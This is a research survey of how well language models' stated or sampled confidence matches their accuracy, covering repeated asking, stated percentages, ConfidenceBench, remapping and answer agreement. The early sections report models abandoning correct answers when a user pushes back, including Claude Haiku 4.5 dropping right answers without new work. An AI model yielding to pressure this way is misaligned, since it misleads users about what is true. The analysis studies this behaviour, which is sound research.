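Asking the same question repeatedly worked better. ChatGPT gave the same answer every time for 81% of the samples it got right and 59% of those it got wrong. If half of all answers are right, a fully stable answer has a 58% chance of being right, compared with 32% for an unstable one. Anyone who took full agreement to mean 100% confidence would still be overconfident by 42 points.

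The temperature contributes to this. If a model gives one answer a probability of 80% and a single alternative 20%, sampling at 0.7 produces the first answer about 88% of the time, so agreement overstates the model's own probability. The larger problem is that many errors persist when the model answers again. Tran took 81 trivia questions that Qwen2.5-7B still got wrong after one request to answer again and kept asking up to the fifth turn, but the model corrected only two of them.

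"Please think again" had a much stronger effect on ChatGPT, which changed 79.48% of its answers on average, according to the slides by Yuan and colleagues. With accuracy near 50%, at least 59% of the right answers must have changed, even if every wrong one did. Random variation can't explain this, since most right answers had stayed the same when the question was simply repeated. The prompt itself made ChatGPT change them, probably because a request to think again suggests that the first answer was wrong.

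Wrong answers changed more often than right ones, so a change was still some evidence of error. *Are You Sure?* (Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues, 2023) found the same pattern in ten models on seven classification tasks. When challenged, GPT-3.5-Turbo, a close relative of the ChatGPT in the earlier tests, changed 54.9% of its right answers and 79.7% of its wrong ones. If half the first answers are right, these rates mean that a first answer the model keeps has a 69% chance of being right, and one it changes has a 41% chance. This signal is about as good as repeated asking, but accuracy fell by an average of 17 points across the ten models after the challenge, so a tester who uses the signal should keep the first answer.

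A model's flip rate depends heavily on the wording of the challenge, so it doesn't measure the model alone. In the study by Laban and colleagues, models changed 23.5% of their answers after "Are you absolutely certain about that?" and 57.3% after "I don't think so, are you sure?"

Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, added a control to separate responses to pressure from ordinary instability. They replayed the same conversation with and without the user's challenge, asked for a new answer both times, and counted only the difference. The control matters because, on longer arithmetic problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed as many as 26% of its answers without being challenged.

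Their arithmetic results also show that a changed answer means different things in different models. When the user asserted the opposite answer, Claude Sonnet 4.6 abandoned wrong answers 51 percentage points more often than right ones, mostly because it redid the calculation. Haiku 4.5 abandoned right answers 16.5 points more often than wrong ones and usually showed no new work. A change was therefore good evidence that Sonnet's first answer was wrong, but weak evidence that Haiku's was right. A tester has to establish which pattern a model follows before using changes as a confidence signal.

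ChatGPT called 95% of its answers true, then changed 79% when told to think again, which looks contradictory if both signals measure one underlying belief. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) found two separate biases in Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview that would produce this combination. The models became more confident in an answer because they had chosen it, and they gave too much weight to opposing advice compared with supporting advice. The true-or-false check could trigger the first bias and "please think again" could trigger the second, although nobody has run the paper's experiment on the early ChatGPT.

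### Inconsistencies in the published figures

The paper reports some of its results inconsistently. The text gives two different values for the same overall average and swaps the names of two proxies. One table has an overall figure for MMLU (92.76) that is lower than both figures it combines, which is impossible for an average. The averages in the text for "please think again" (87.64% and 48.41%) don't match the four datasets in the table, apparently because they also include modified arithmetic.

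The headline figures are also slightly inconsistent. Mean confidence exceeds accuracy by 43.65 points, but the ECE, which should be at least that large, is 43.11. These discrepancies are too small to cast doubt on ChatGPT's overconfidence, but they make differences of a point or two between the paper's averages meaningless.

### Did ChatGPT rely on simple cues?

TruthfulQA questions have between 2 and 11 options, so ChatGPT could produce a high correlation just by stating less confidence when there were more options, even if it had no ability to judge its own answers. Yuan and colleagues therefore compared the questions at each confidence level. Perplexity, in the last column, measures how unlikely the wording is according to a language model, in this case GPT-2 large.

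| Stated confidence | Average number of options | Average length | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.67 | 274 | 10.72 |
| 95% | 5.21 | 338 | 8.57 |
| 90% | 5.28 | 320 | 9.11 |
| 85% | 5.66 | 355 | 7.92 |
| 80% | 5.27 | 318 | 8.71 |

The paper notes that the most confident group has fewer options and shorter questions, but reports no apparent correlation. This is hard to reconcile with the results of the weighting it uses for its headline figure of 95.16%. Weighting each confidence level by its number of answers gives correlations with confidence of −0.78 for the number of options, 0.65 for perplexity and −0.54 for question length.

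The conclusion still holds for the number of options, because the differences are too small to matter. Reducing the number of options from 5.27 to 4.67 raises the chance of a lucky guess from roughly 19% to 21%, while ChatGPT's accuracy rose from 31% at 80% confidence to 67% at 100%. Length and perplexity are harder to dismiss because nobody knows how much either should affect accuracy.

The researchers also looked for cues in the subject matter. They converted each question into a numerical summary of its meaning and plotted the results in two dimensions, where questions with different confidence levels were mixed together. A two-dimensional plot can hide patterns in the full data. A stronger test would be to train a small model to predict ChatGPT's confidence from the question alone, then check whether those predictions tracked accuracy as well as ChatGPT's own confidence did.

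The last signal tested was difficulty. In MMLU mathematics, average confidence was 96.60% at elementary level, 95.73% at high-school level and 94.90% at college level. The paper takes these nearly constant averages as evidence that ChatGPT wasn't simply basing its confidence on difficulty. But accuracy on the three tests was 45%, 34% and 35%, so the confidence was also poorly calibrated. ChatGPT was less confident in high-school psychology (92.95%), where it got 83% right, than in elementary mathematics. Across the 15 tests in the table, the correlation between average confidence and accuracy is −0.46. That is too few tests to establish a negative relationship, but there is no sign that ChatGPT was more confident in the subjects it was better at.

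### The comparison with Alpaca and text-davinci-002

Yuan and colleagues found no simple cue that satisfied them, so they looked to training for an explanation. They ran the TruthfulQA test on two other models, Alpaca and OpenAI's text-davinci-002, neither of which had itself gone through reinforcement learning.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Mean confidence (%) | Correlation (%) | Monotonicity score (%) |
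|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 18.89 | 82.32 | −16.37 | 15.89 |
| text-davinci-002 | 28.98 | 87.97 | −20.69 | 25.10 |
| ChatGPT | 50.49 | 92.49 | 95.16 | 78.91 |

The researchers guess that reinforcement learning made the difference. They suggest that some of the rewards in ChatGPT's training may have discouraged it from answering in certain cases, and that it could have learned to recognise its own uncertainty as a by-product. The hypothesis is reasonable, but the comparison can't test it because the three models differ in too many other ways.

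The models differ most obviously in size. Alpaca has 7 billion parameters and text-davinci-002 has 175 billion, according to the paper. Their training data also differ. In *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) trained Meta's LLaMA 7B on 52,000 examples written by text-davinci-003. This test used someone else's replica of that model. ChatGPT started from a model in the GPT-3.5 series, which OpenAI then trained with rewards based on human rankings of its replies.

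Reinforcement learning also had some influence on the other two models, Alpaca and text-davinci-002. Alpaca learned from examples generated by text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with reinforcement learning. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 partly on highly rated outputs from earlier models, and it has not said how it trained all of those models.

Accuracy may matter most. TruthfulQA questions have about five options on average, so random guessing would get at least about 19% right, and Alpaca got 18.89%. If a model is only guessing, its confidence has no better or worse answers to track, so any correlation is noise, whatever its training. Alpaca's two scores have opposite signs, with a negative correlation and a positive monotonicity score. The same is true of text-davinci-002, which did somewhat better than chance. ChatGPT's results also count somewhat against the hypothesis, because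 the same reinforcement learning preceded its negative correlation on modified arithmetic.

A fair test would compare one model before and after a single stage of training, on the same questions. Outsiders can't do that for these models, and they can't repeat the original comparison either, because OpenAI withdrew text-davinci-002 in January 2024. Open-weight models can be tested before and after post-training as a whole. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) found that post-training made calibration worse in all six models it examined.

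## Asking a model to state its confidence

Asking for a number is the easiest way to get a confidence from a chat model, because it takes a single reply and works on every model. But the number depends on how the tester asks. A prompt can request the confidence with the answer or in a later turn, and as a percentage or a phrase. It can also ask for several candidate answers instead of one, or for written reasoning first.

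Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, tried these options on chat models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. They used 1,000 questions from TriviaQA (general trivia), 1,000 from SciQ (science exams) and the 817 from TruthfulQA, all with free-text answers. The ECE of GPT-3.5-turbo, the ChatGPT model of June 2023, varied a lot with the form of the request:

| Request | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
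|---|---|---|---|
| One guess and a percentage in the same reply | 0.068 | 0.234 | 0.389 |
| One guess, percentage in a second turn | 0.131 | 0.340 | 0.431 |
| Reasoning and one guess, percentage in a second turn | 0.110 | 0.323 | 0.419 |
| Two guesses with percentages in the same reply | 0.050 | 0.132 | 0.361 |
| Four guesses with percentages in the same reply | 0.054 | 0.065 | 0.203 |
| One guess and a phrase, valued by a survey | 0.062 | 0.166 | 0.306 |
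| One guess and a phrase, valued by past accuracy | 0.058 | 0.064 | 0.125 |

(The paper describes ECE as an average of "(squared)" gaps, so these values may not be comparable with those of other studies.)

### What each choice in the prompt changes

A user can ask for an answer and a confidence together, or ask for the answer first and then, in a second turn, how likely it is to be right. In the two-turn version, the model can no longer change its answer when it judges it. For ChatGPT with one guess, this made ECE worse on all three question sets. Newer models don't all err in the same direction. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* tested Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash on 99 trivia questions. Asking for confidence in a second call raised DeepSeek's ECE from 0.029 to 0.133, but this time because the model was underconfident, with a mean confidence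 of 78% and an accuracy of 91%. Sonnet's ECE rose only from 0.048 to 0.075, and its AUROC rose slightly, from 0.937 to 0.959. Each model got only eight or nine answers wrong, so such small differences in AUROC mean little.

The second turn can also happen in a new conversation, where nothing marks the answer as the model's own. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, call this self-probing. They reasoned that people spot mistakes more easily in someone else's work. Among the five prompts they compared, self-probing had the most consistent advantage over a plain request on GPT-4.

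A model can state its confidence as a percentage or as a phrase such as "likely", which has no numerical value until the tester assigns one. Tian and colleagues tried values from a social media survey of 123 people, and also values based on how often answers given with each phrase had been right on a separate set of questions. On every question set, the survey values gave ChatGPT's phrases a slightly lower ECE than its percentages, but gave Claude 2's phrases a higher one. The values based on past accuracy did much better on the two harder sets. That comparison favours the phrases, though, because the tester has used labelled data to correct them but not the percentages.

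**One answer or several candidates.** A model that divides probability among four guesses has less to give its top guess. It might give 90% when asked for one answer, but 60%, 20%, 10% and 5% when asked for four. The tester then takes the top guess as the answer and 60% as the confidence. Asking for four guesses instead of one cut ChatGPT's ECE on SciQ from 0.234 to 0.065, and GPT-4's from 0.201 to 0.056.

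Lowering confidence on every answer doesn't help to tell right answers from wrong ones. Tian and colleagues measured how well confidence separates the two by dropping the least confident answers step by step and averaging the accuracy of the rest. Asking ChatGPT for four guesses instead of one raised this score slightly on SciQ, from 0.744 to 0.763, but lowered it on TruthfulQA, from 0.545 to 0.455.

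**With or without written reasoning.** Reasoning changes a model's answers more than its stated confidence. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Xiong and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.66 for GPT-3.5 when it answered directly and 0.10 when it worked through the problem first. ECE fell because accuracy rose closer to the model's stated confidence, which stayed mostly between 80% and 100%. AUROC also fell, from 0.65 to 0.55. With reasoning, GPT-4 solved 93.6% of the problems and stated 100% confidence on every one, so its ECE of 0.064 equals its error rate, and its confidence contained no information about which answers were wrong. On the factual questions in the table above, where working through steps helps less, reasoning hardly changed ChatGPT's ECE.

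Xiong and colleagues also tried asking the model for its confidence in each step of its reasoning and multiplying the results. Five steps at 95% each give a final confidence of 77%. This method lowers confidence more for long solutions than for short ones, whether or not the long ones are more likely to be wrong.

### Better than the alternative, but still overconfident

Tian and colleagues concluded that the confidence a chat model states can often be better calibrated than the model's own probabilities. At about the same time, Xiong and colleagues concluded that stated confidence is badly inflated and that no prompt reliably fixes it. These results are compatible, because stated confidence can be better calibrated than the model's probabilities and still be much too high.

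With one guess, stated confidence had a lower ECE than the baseline in 12 of the 15 combinations of model and question set. With four guesses, it had a lower ECE in 14, and in the remaining combination the two ECEs differed by 0.001. The paper calls the baseline the model's conditional probability, and one of its figures labels it "log probabilities". But most of the models were closed and returned no token probabilities, so the researchers asked each question ten times and used the share of replies that gave the most common answer, which this report calls answer agreement.

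Models that beat that baseline could still be very poorly calibrated. On TruthfulQA, GPT-4's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.350, compared with 0.445 for the baseline. On trivia, which GPT-4 found easy, its ECE was 0.024.

Xiong and colleagues used harder material, including arithmetic, object counting and professional law, and measured confidence in absolute terms. With a plain request, average ECE over eight datasets ran from 0.52 for GPT-3 down to 0.18 for GPT-4. Average AUROC was 0.51 for GPT-3, which is almost chance, and 0.63 for GPT-4. Most confidences were multiples of five between 80% and 100%. The best prompt also depended on the task, as these ECE values for GPT-3.5 show:

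| Dataset | Reasoning first | Several guesses |
|---|---|---|
| School maths | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Working out dates | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| Yes-no questions needing several facts | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Professional law | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| Business ethics | 0.30 | 0.12 |

Asking GPT-3.5 to reason helped most on questions it could answer by calculation. On law and ethics questions, which depended on recall, asking for several guesses worked much better.

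In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) later compared stated confidence with real token probabilities. They gave 1,000 four-option factual questions to GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B. They recorded the token probability of the chosen option, then asked the model in a separate call to rate its answer with one of ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each standing for a range of ten percentage points.

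Stated confidence had lower ECE in three of the four models (for example, 0.241 against 0.388 for Gemma), and the two measures were nearly tied for GPT-4o. But token probabilities had higher AUROC in all four, at 0.63 to 0.75 compared with 0.53 to 0.60. This fits both 2023 studies. Stated numbers tend to be less inflated than raw token probabilities but worse at identifying errors. Xiong and colleagues found a similar difference in AUROC, with 0.522 for black-box methods and 0.605 for methods that read a model's internals.

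### ConfidenceBench

The models in those early studies are now several generations old. ConfidenceBench, which ffrench-Constant and colleagues published in 2026, covers 15 commercial models from the GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 and 3.1 families. Each model answered the 200 private questions three times, with 50 questions in each of four categories:

- **Spatial reasoning.** Someone puts a marble into a mug with a hole in the bottom and turns the mug upside down on a table. Where is the marble?
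- **High-precision mathematics.** Take the third decimal digit of √867, multiply it by √456, and round to the nearest integer.
- **Word lookup.** Give the fifth word of a particular chapter in one of the Harry Potter novels.
- **Unknowable.** What colour was the kiosk on a particular street corner in Madrid on 1 April 2026?

Brier scores ranged from 0.103 for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to 0.367 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Random guessing at 25% confidence scores 0.1875. A Brier score also depends on accuracy, so the last column of the next table shows the score each model would have got by always stating its average accuracy.

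| | Accuracy | Brier score | Brier score of a constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human tester | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5, standard effort | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| GPT-5, low effort | 74.9% | 0.141 | 0.188 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

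Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tie for the best Brier score, but Opus 4.6 improved more on its constant-confidence baseline. It also did better on a smoothed version of ECE, scoring 0.059 against Gemini's 0.115. Flash-Lite's stated confidences clustered near 25% or between 80% and 100%, with little relation to accuracy, and its score was worse than the random guesser's in all four categories. It was one of the newest Google models in the test, so a later release date does not guarantee better calibration.

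GPT-5 scored 0.141 at low reasoning effort, 0.117 at standard and 0.121 at high. Some reasoning seems to help, but the difference between standard and high is smaller than the variation between runs.

The larger model of a generation usually did better. Opus beat Sonnet at each release, and Gemini Pro beat Gemini Flash. But GPT-5 Mini (0.131) and GPT-5 Nano (0.133) both scored better than full-size GPT-5 at low effort, although the paper presents the pattern as true of all families. Nano's score is harder to interpret because many of its replies were unusable.

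The one human volunteer's reported accuracies were 92% for spatial questions, 88% for mathematics, 56% for word lookup and 28% for unknowable questions. With 50 questions in each category, these average 66%, not the reported 70.5%, so one of the figures must be wrong. If the volunteer had given each category's accuracy as the confidence for every question in it, the Brier score would have been about 0.157. The volunteer's actual score of 0.105 is clearly better, so the confidences must also have separated right answers from wrong ones within categories. This is only one person's result, so it can't represent people in general.

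On unknowable questions, the better models were underconfident. They stated 25% confidence, as the prompt suggested for a random guess, but were right far more often than that. Perhaps the four options were not equally plausible, since some colours are more common than others for a kiosk. The models' stated confidence accounted for the missing information but not for their ability to make an informed guess.

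ConfidenceBench mixes questions that a strong model can solve with questions that nobody can answer from memory. This makes a good score easier to get than on a set of uniformly hard exam questions, because a model gains a lot just by telling the two kinds apart.

### Newer models

Other studies from late 2026 reach somewhat newer models, with smaller tests. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) examines how AI agents answer questions from evidence, in a "clean" and a "buried" version of the task. In the clean version, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave all 123 of its answers a confidence of 90% or more. The average was 98.5%, and 82.9% of the answers were right. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 used more of the scale:

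| Claude Fable 5's stated confidence | Clean: answers | Clean: accuracy | Buried: answers | Buried: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 60% | 1 | 100% | 6 | 17% |
| 60–79% | 5 | 80% | 5 | 100% |
| 80–89% | 20 | 65% | 26 | 65% |
| 90–100% | 97 | 95% | 81 | 89% |

The model's mean stated confidence was about 92% in the clean version, where it got 89% right, and 88% in the buried version, where it got 81% right. So it was only slightly overconfident, and a stated confidence in the eighties was a useful sign that its answer might be wrong.

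The same two models did far worse at a task with few clues. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) asked six models to identify the work of a teenage author and state their confidence. The correlation between confidence and being right was 0.12 for Claude Fable 5, about zero for GPT-5.6 Sol and −0.14 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.6 Sol lowered its average confidence to 62% on this task, so it doesn't always report confidence near 100%, but its confidence did not predict which of its answers were right.

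None of these studies includes GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4, the strongest public models at the end of 2026. The most recent models they cover are Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, including the Sol Ultra version that Khaitan and colleagues tested on open conjectures. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions from many subjects, is the obvious benchmark for comparing the newest models, because Scale AI computes a calibration error from each model's stated confidence. A search turned up no calibration error for GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4.

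That calibration error also differs from ECE because it is the root mean square of the gaps, which gives more weight to large ones. If half of a model's answers have a gap of zero and half have a gap of 40 points, ECE is 20 points and the root mean square is 28.

### Sensitivity to wording

A model's stated confidence can change with the wording of the prompt, even when the answer stays the same. In the test of Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash, the researchers kept each answer fixed and asked for the confidence again, once with a paraphrased prompt and once by asking for the probability that the answer was wrong. The confidence changed by 4 to 8 points on average. For between 4% and 9% of the answers, it crossed an 80% threshold. If people used that threshold to choose which answers to check, the wording of the prompt would determine whether they checked these.

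*Calibration Is Not Enough* defines three measurements for this kind of check that don't need an answer key. Robustness is 1 minus the standard deviation of the confidence across equivalent prompts, averaged over questions. Stability is the same calculation across answers that differ only in wording, such as "Washington" and "George Washington". Sensitivity measures how much more the confidence changes when the answer has a different meaning.

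A simulation in the paper shows why sensitivity matters. Each question has a difficulty d, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and each answer to it is right with probability 1 − d. A confidence method that uses only the difficulty assigns every answer a confidence of 1 − d. Its ECE is 0.01 and its AUROC is 0.83, which would look excellent in a benchmark. But it assigns the same confidence to right and wrong answers to the same question, so its sensitivity is zero. The researchers then tested five confidence methods, including stated confidence, on nine models. Methods with good calibration or ranking often failed on robustness or sensitivity.

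**Small models on hard questions.** *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) audited open-weight models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, using five versions of each prompt. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question, the five main models answered 16% to 29% of the questions correctly, but their average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points higher than their accuracy. All five were still overconfident when asked for a percentage instead of a decimal between 0 and 1.

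On this test, stated confidence was worse calibrated than token probabilities, with an ECE of 0.61 to 0.78 compared with 0.09 to 0.50. So the advantage that Tian and colleagues found for stated confidence doesn't extend to small models on questions they mostly get wrong. On four easier tasks, such as sorting news stories by topic, stated confidence sometimes had the lower ECE. The token figures are also sensitive to how the probabilities are normalised, a choice that changed ECE by 0.149 on average.

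One of the five models, Mistral-7B, often failed to state a readable confidence. With one paraphrase of the prompt, it stated one in only 0.2% of replies on film reviews and 0.6% on news stories. With three other versions, it passed the researchers' 80% minimum in 12 of 15 tests. An average over all versions would have shown 60% to 70% and hidden that one prompt almost always failed.

People become less overconfident when they consider how they might be wrong, so showing a model alternative answers might help too. *Mind the Confidence Gap* (Chhikara, 2025) tested nine models on factual questions twice, first without options and then with the right answer listed among three plausible wrong ones. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, GPT-4o's expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.450 to 0.037, and GPT-4o mini's from 0.750 to 0.320.

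Most of that improvement came from the task becoming easier. With the right answer among the options, even a random guess is right a quarter of the time, and the accuracy of all nine models rose by 38 to 45 points. If a model was overconfident at every confidence level, its mean confidence can be estimated by adding its ECE to its accuracy. By this estimate, GPT-4o mini's confidence was about 83% without the options and 79% with them, and no model's mean confidence changed by more than about 9 points. On the easier TriviaQA questions, where accuracy had less room to rise, the options made ECE slightly worse for GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that seeing alternatives lowers a model's confidence. A better test would list only wrong answers, or alternatives that the model had produced itself.

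### Does the stated number affect what a model does?

The four-model experiment by Kumaran and colleagues suggests that a model's stated confidence has some meaning, even though the number shifts with the wording and ranks answers poorly. After recording each model's confidence, the researchers asked the same questions again, with abstaining as a fifth option. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of them, and its accuracy on the rest was 69.1%, compared with 63.7% when it had to answer every question.

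For all four models, the earlier confidence ratings helped predict which questions the model would later decline, even after controlling for token probabilities, question difficulty and subject matter. The stated rating and the token probability were only moderately correlated (0.32 to 0.43), and each improved the prediction. So the rating reflects something that also influences the decision to answer, though it is a poor guide to whether the answer is right.

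To test whether confidence causes abstention, the researchers compared Gemma's internal activity on high-confidence and low-confidence questions, then added or subtracted the difference while it answered new ones. Gemma abstained 66.5% of the time when pushed most strongly towards low confidence, and 7.0% when pushed most strongly towards high confidence. This shows that an internal confidence signal drives abstention, but not that the stated rating does, because the researchers had chosen those first questions by token probability.

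In the last part of the experiment, the researchers prompted the models to abstain if they were less than a given percentage sure, as a developer might do to make a chatbot more careful. The models followed this instruction only loosely. When GPT-4o's corrected token probabilities put its confidence at 80%, it should have answered at any threshold up to 80%, but it abstained half the time at a threshold of 46%. DeepSeek came close to the correct behaviour, abstaining half the time at a threshold of 76%. Gemma almost never abstained with the original prompt until the threshold reached 80%, so the researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases and picked the one that worked best. A threshold in a prompt therefore needs testing like any other confidence signal.

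### Remapping with labelled data

Remapping replaces each stated confidence with the accuracy observed at that level, as in the earlier relabelling of ChatGPT's TruthfulQA answers. Kumaran and colleagues used isotonic regression, which also merges neighbouring levels if accuracy falls as confidence rises. For example, it would merge the 80% and 85% levels in the ChatGPT histogram and assign 30.8% to both.

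They worked out the new values on 1,000 labelled questions and applied them to another 1,000 from the same dataset:

| Model | ECE as stated | ECE after remapping | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 671B | 0.159 | 0.032 | 0.559 |
| Qwen 80B | 0.187 | 0.005 | 0.604 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.241 | 0.018 | 0.533 |
| GPT-4o | 0.266 | 0.001 | 0.546 |

The paper's text gives the range after remapping as 0.005 to 0.032, which omits GPT-4o's value. The differences among the lowest values mean little. With 1,000 questions, chance alone moves accuracy by more than a percentage point, so an ECE of 0.001 is partly luck.

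Remapping corrects the level of confidence, which matters when a decision depends on the number. Under the 90% rule from the first section, an answer with a stated confidence of 95% goes through unchecked. If remapping lowers that confidence to 65%, someone rightly checks the answer.

As with ChatGPT, remapping the stated confidence doesn't make it better at ranking correct answers above wrong ones, so AUROC stays about the same. GPT-4o's AUROC is 0.546, where 0.5 is chance, so its remapped confidence matches its accuracy on average but is little help to someone who can check only a tenth of the answers and has to choose which ones.

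The method also needs labelled questions similar to those the model will be asked. Kumaran and colleagues didn't test their curves on a second dataset, and the GPT-4 results of Tian and colleagues show that a curve based on one dataset could fail on another. With one guess, GPT-4's ECE was 0.024 on TriviaQA and 0.350 on TruthfulQA. A curve based on TriviaQA would barely change GPT-4's confidences, so most of the error on TruthfulQA would remain. A curve based on TruthfulQA would make GPT-4 badly underconfident on TriviaQA.

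The curve can still work after a smaller change. When Claude Fable 5 stated a confidence in the eighties, it was right 65% of the time in both the clean and buried versions of the evidence task, so a curve from the clean version would be about right for those answers in the buried version. For answers at 90% or more, it would be 6 points too high. These samples are small, but they suggest that a curve carries over best when the new questions are similar in difficulty to the old ones. A developer can check whether a curve carries over by labelling a few hundred questions from the intended use, and has to repeat the check when the model or the prompt changes.

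Training a model to state its confidence more accurately has a similar limit. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, trained ten open-weight models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a factual multiple-choice question right. On questions close to the training data, the models' confidence after training tracked accuracy. In other domains it tracked how consistently a model gave the same answer, so the model still reported high confidence in errors it made every time.

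## Inferring confidence from repeated answers or from a second model

A tester can also estimate a model's confidence without asking the model to state it. One method is to ask the same question many times and see how often the answers agree. Another is to use a second model that provides token probabilities or has been trained to spot wrong answers.

### How to measure answer agreement

1. Ask the question n times, each time in a new conversation.
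2. Group the answers that mean the same thing.
3. Take the largest group as the model's answer, and its share of the n answers as the confidence.

Suppose a tester asks ten times which country has the most time zones:

| Reply | Times given |
|---|---|
| Russia | 4 |
| France | 3 |
| France, with 12 time zones | 2 |
| It's France | 1 |

Grouping the responses by meaning gives France as the answer, with 60% confidence. (France is correct if overseas territories count.) Grouping them by exact wording gives Russia, with 40% confidence. The grouping rule can change the answer as well as the confidence. Confidence is too low if the rule splits equivalent answers and too high if it merges different ones. For free text, researchers usually use another language model to group the answers, but that model also makes mistakes.

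Agreement is also less reliable when it is measured from few answers. With ten answers, it can only change in steps of 10 percentage points, and even ten identical answers can come from a model that is much less consistent. A model that gives its usual answer 74% of the time will still give it ten times in a row about once in 20 tries. Small samples also inflate agreement. If a model is equally likely to give either of two answers, the more frequent one makes up an average of 69% of five replies, 62% of ten and 56% of fifty, although the true share is 50%.

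Lowering the temperature also raises agreement. If a model's token probabilities are 60% for "France" and 40% for "Russia", France's expected share of the answers is 60% at temperature 1, 64% at 0.7 and 69% at 0.5. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most likely token, so agreement is 100% whatever the probabilities were. Longer answers have no such simple formula, because the temperature acts on every token.

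### Why agreement can match accuracy in a base model

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, call a model semantically calibrated if the level of agreement among its repeated answers matches the accuracy of its most common answer. For example, among questions where the largest group of equivalent answers has a 70% share, that group's answer should be right 70% of the time. They explain why base models can be calibrated this way even though nothing in their training explicitly rewards it.

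Next-token training penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the text that actually followed. Take a set of questions with two possible answers each, where the model puts 70% on its favourite, counting all wordings, but the favourite is right only 60% of the time. The average penalty for choosing between the answers is

−(0.6 ln 0.7 + 0.4 ln 0.3) = 0.696

If the model put 60% on its favourite instead, the penalty would be 0.673. Training should make such an easy improvement. The paper proves that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense if and only if no adjustment of this kind, such as lowering the favourite to 60% whenever it has 70%, would reduce the penalty.

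A model writes one token at a time, so to make "France" less likely in all its wordings, it has to adjust its first token, which might be "France", "It" or "The". To do that, it needs to estimate from the question alone how likely it is to end up answering France, whether or not that answer is correct. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore predict that a base model will be calibrated when it can easily predict its own distribution of answers before it starts to write. Only the equivalence between calibration and the penalty has a full proof. That training finds every easy improvement is an assumption with partial theoretical support.

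The theory gives no reason to expect calibration after post-training with rewards, because that training no longer minimises the next-token penalty. It also predicts calibration problems when a model reasons step by step, because the model usually can't predict its answer before it finishes reasoning.

The researchers ran more than 650 evaluations to test this, using models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They drew 50 answers per question at temperature 1, on trivia, hard factual questions and two sets of maths problems. Base models that answered immediately, in a word or a sentence, were nearly all well calibrated, regardless of size. Post-trained models were often overconfident. In one family based on Mistral-7B, calibration stayed fairly good after training to imitate good replies, but became much worse after further training on preferences between replies.

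Base models that reasoned step by step on maths were underconfident instead. Suppose 60% of a model's attempts reach the right answer and the rest scatter over many wrong ones. The right answer will almost always be the most common, so the most common answer is right close to 100% of the time, while agreement is only 60%. Agreement therefore understates accuracy for a user who takes the most common of many answers, but it is a good estimate for a user who takes a single reply.

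The researchers also tested the proposed mechanism more directly. They added a small component to Qwen2.5 base models and trained it to predict, from a school maths question alone, which answers the model would give. The models that learned this more easily were also better calibrated. This fits the theory, but it is a correlation on one set of questions and in one model family.

### Agreement in five commercial models

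In *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) compared two measures of confidence in commercial chat models, the agreement among a model's repeated answers and the confidence it states. They drew 50 answers to each question and had GPT-5.4 group them by meaning. The questions came from SimpleQA, Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) and PopQA, which asks about little-known people and things.

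The Sem-ECE framework calculates ECE from agreement in two ways. The same-sample estimate, which is the ordinary one, is the largest group's share of all the answers. The held-out estimate finds the largest group in one half of the answers and measures that answer's share in the other half. For example, with ten answers from a model whose true split is 60% France and 40% Russia, the same-sample estimate averages 65%, because chance tends to inflate the share of whichever answer comes out ahead. The held-out estimate averages 54%, because Russia, with a true share of only 40%, is sometimes the largest group in the five answers used to pick one. Both estimates approach 60% as the number of answers grows.

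The table shows ECE for stated confidence and for the held-out version of agreement:

| Model | SimpleQA: stated | SimpleQA: agreement | HLE: stated | HLE: agreement | PopQA: stated | PopQA: agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.52 | 0.18 | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
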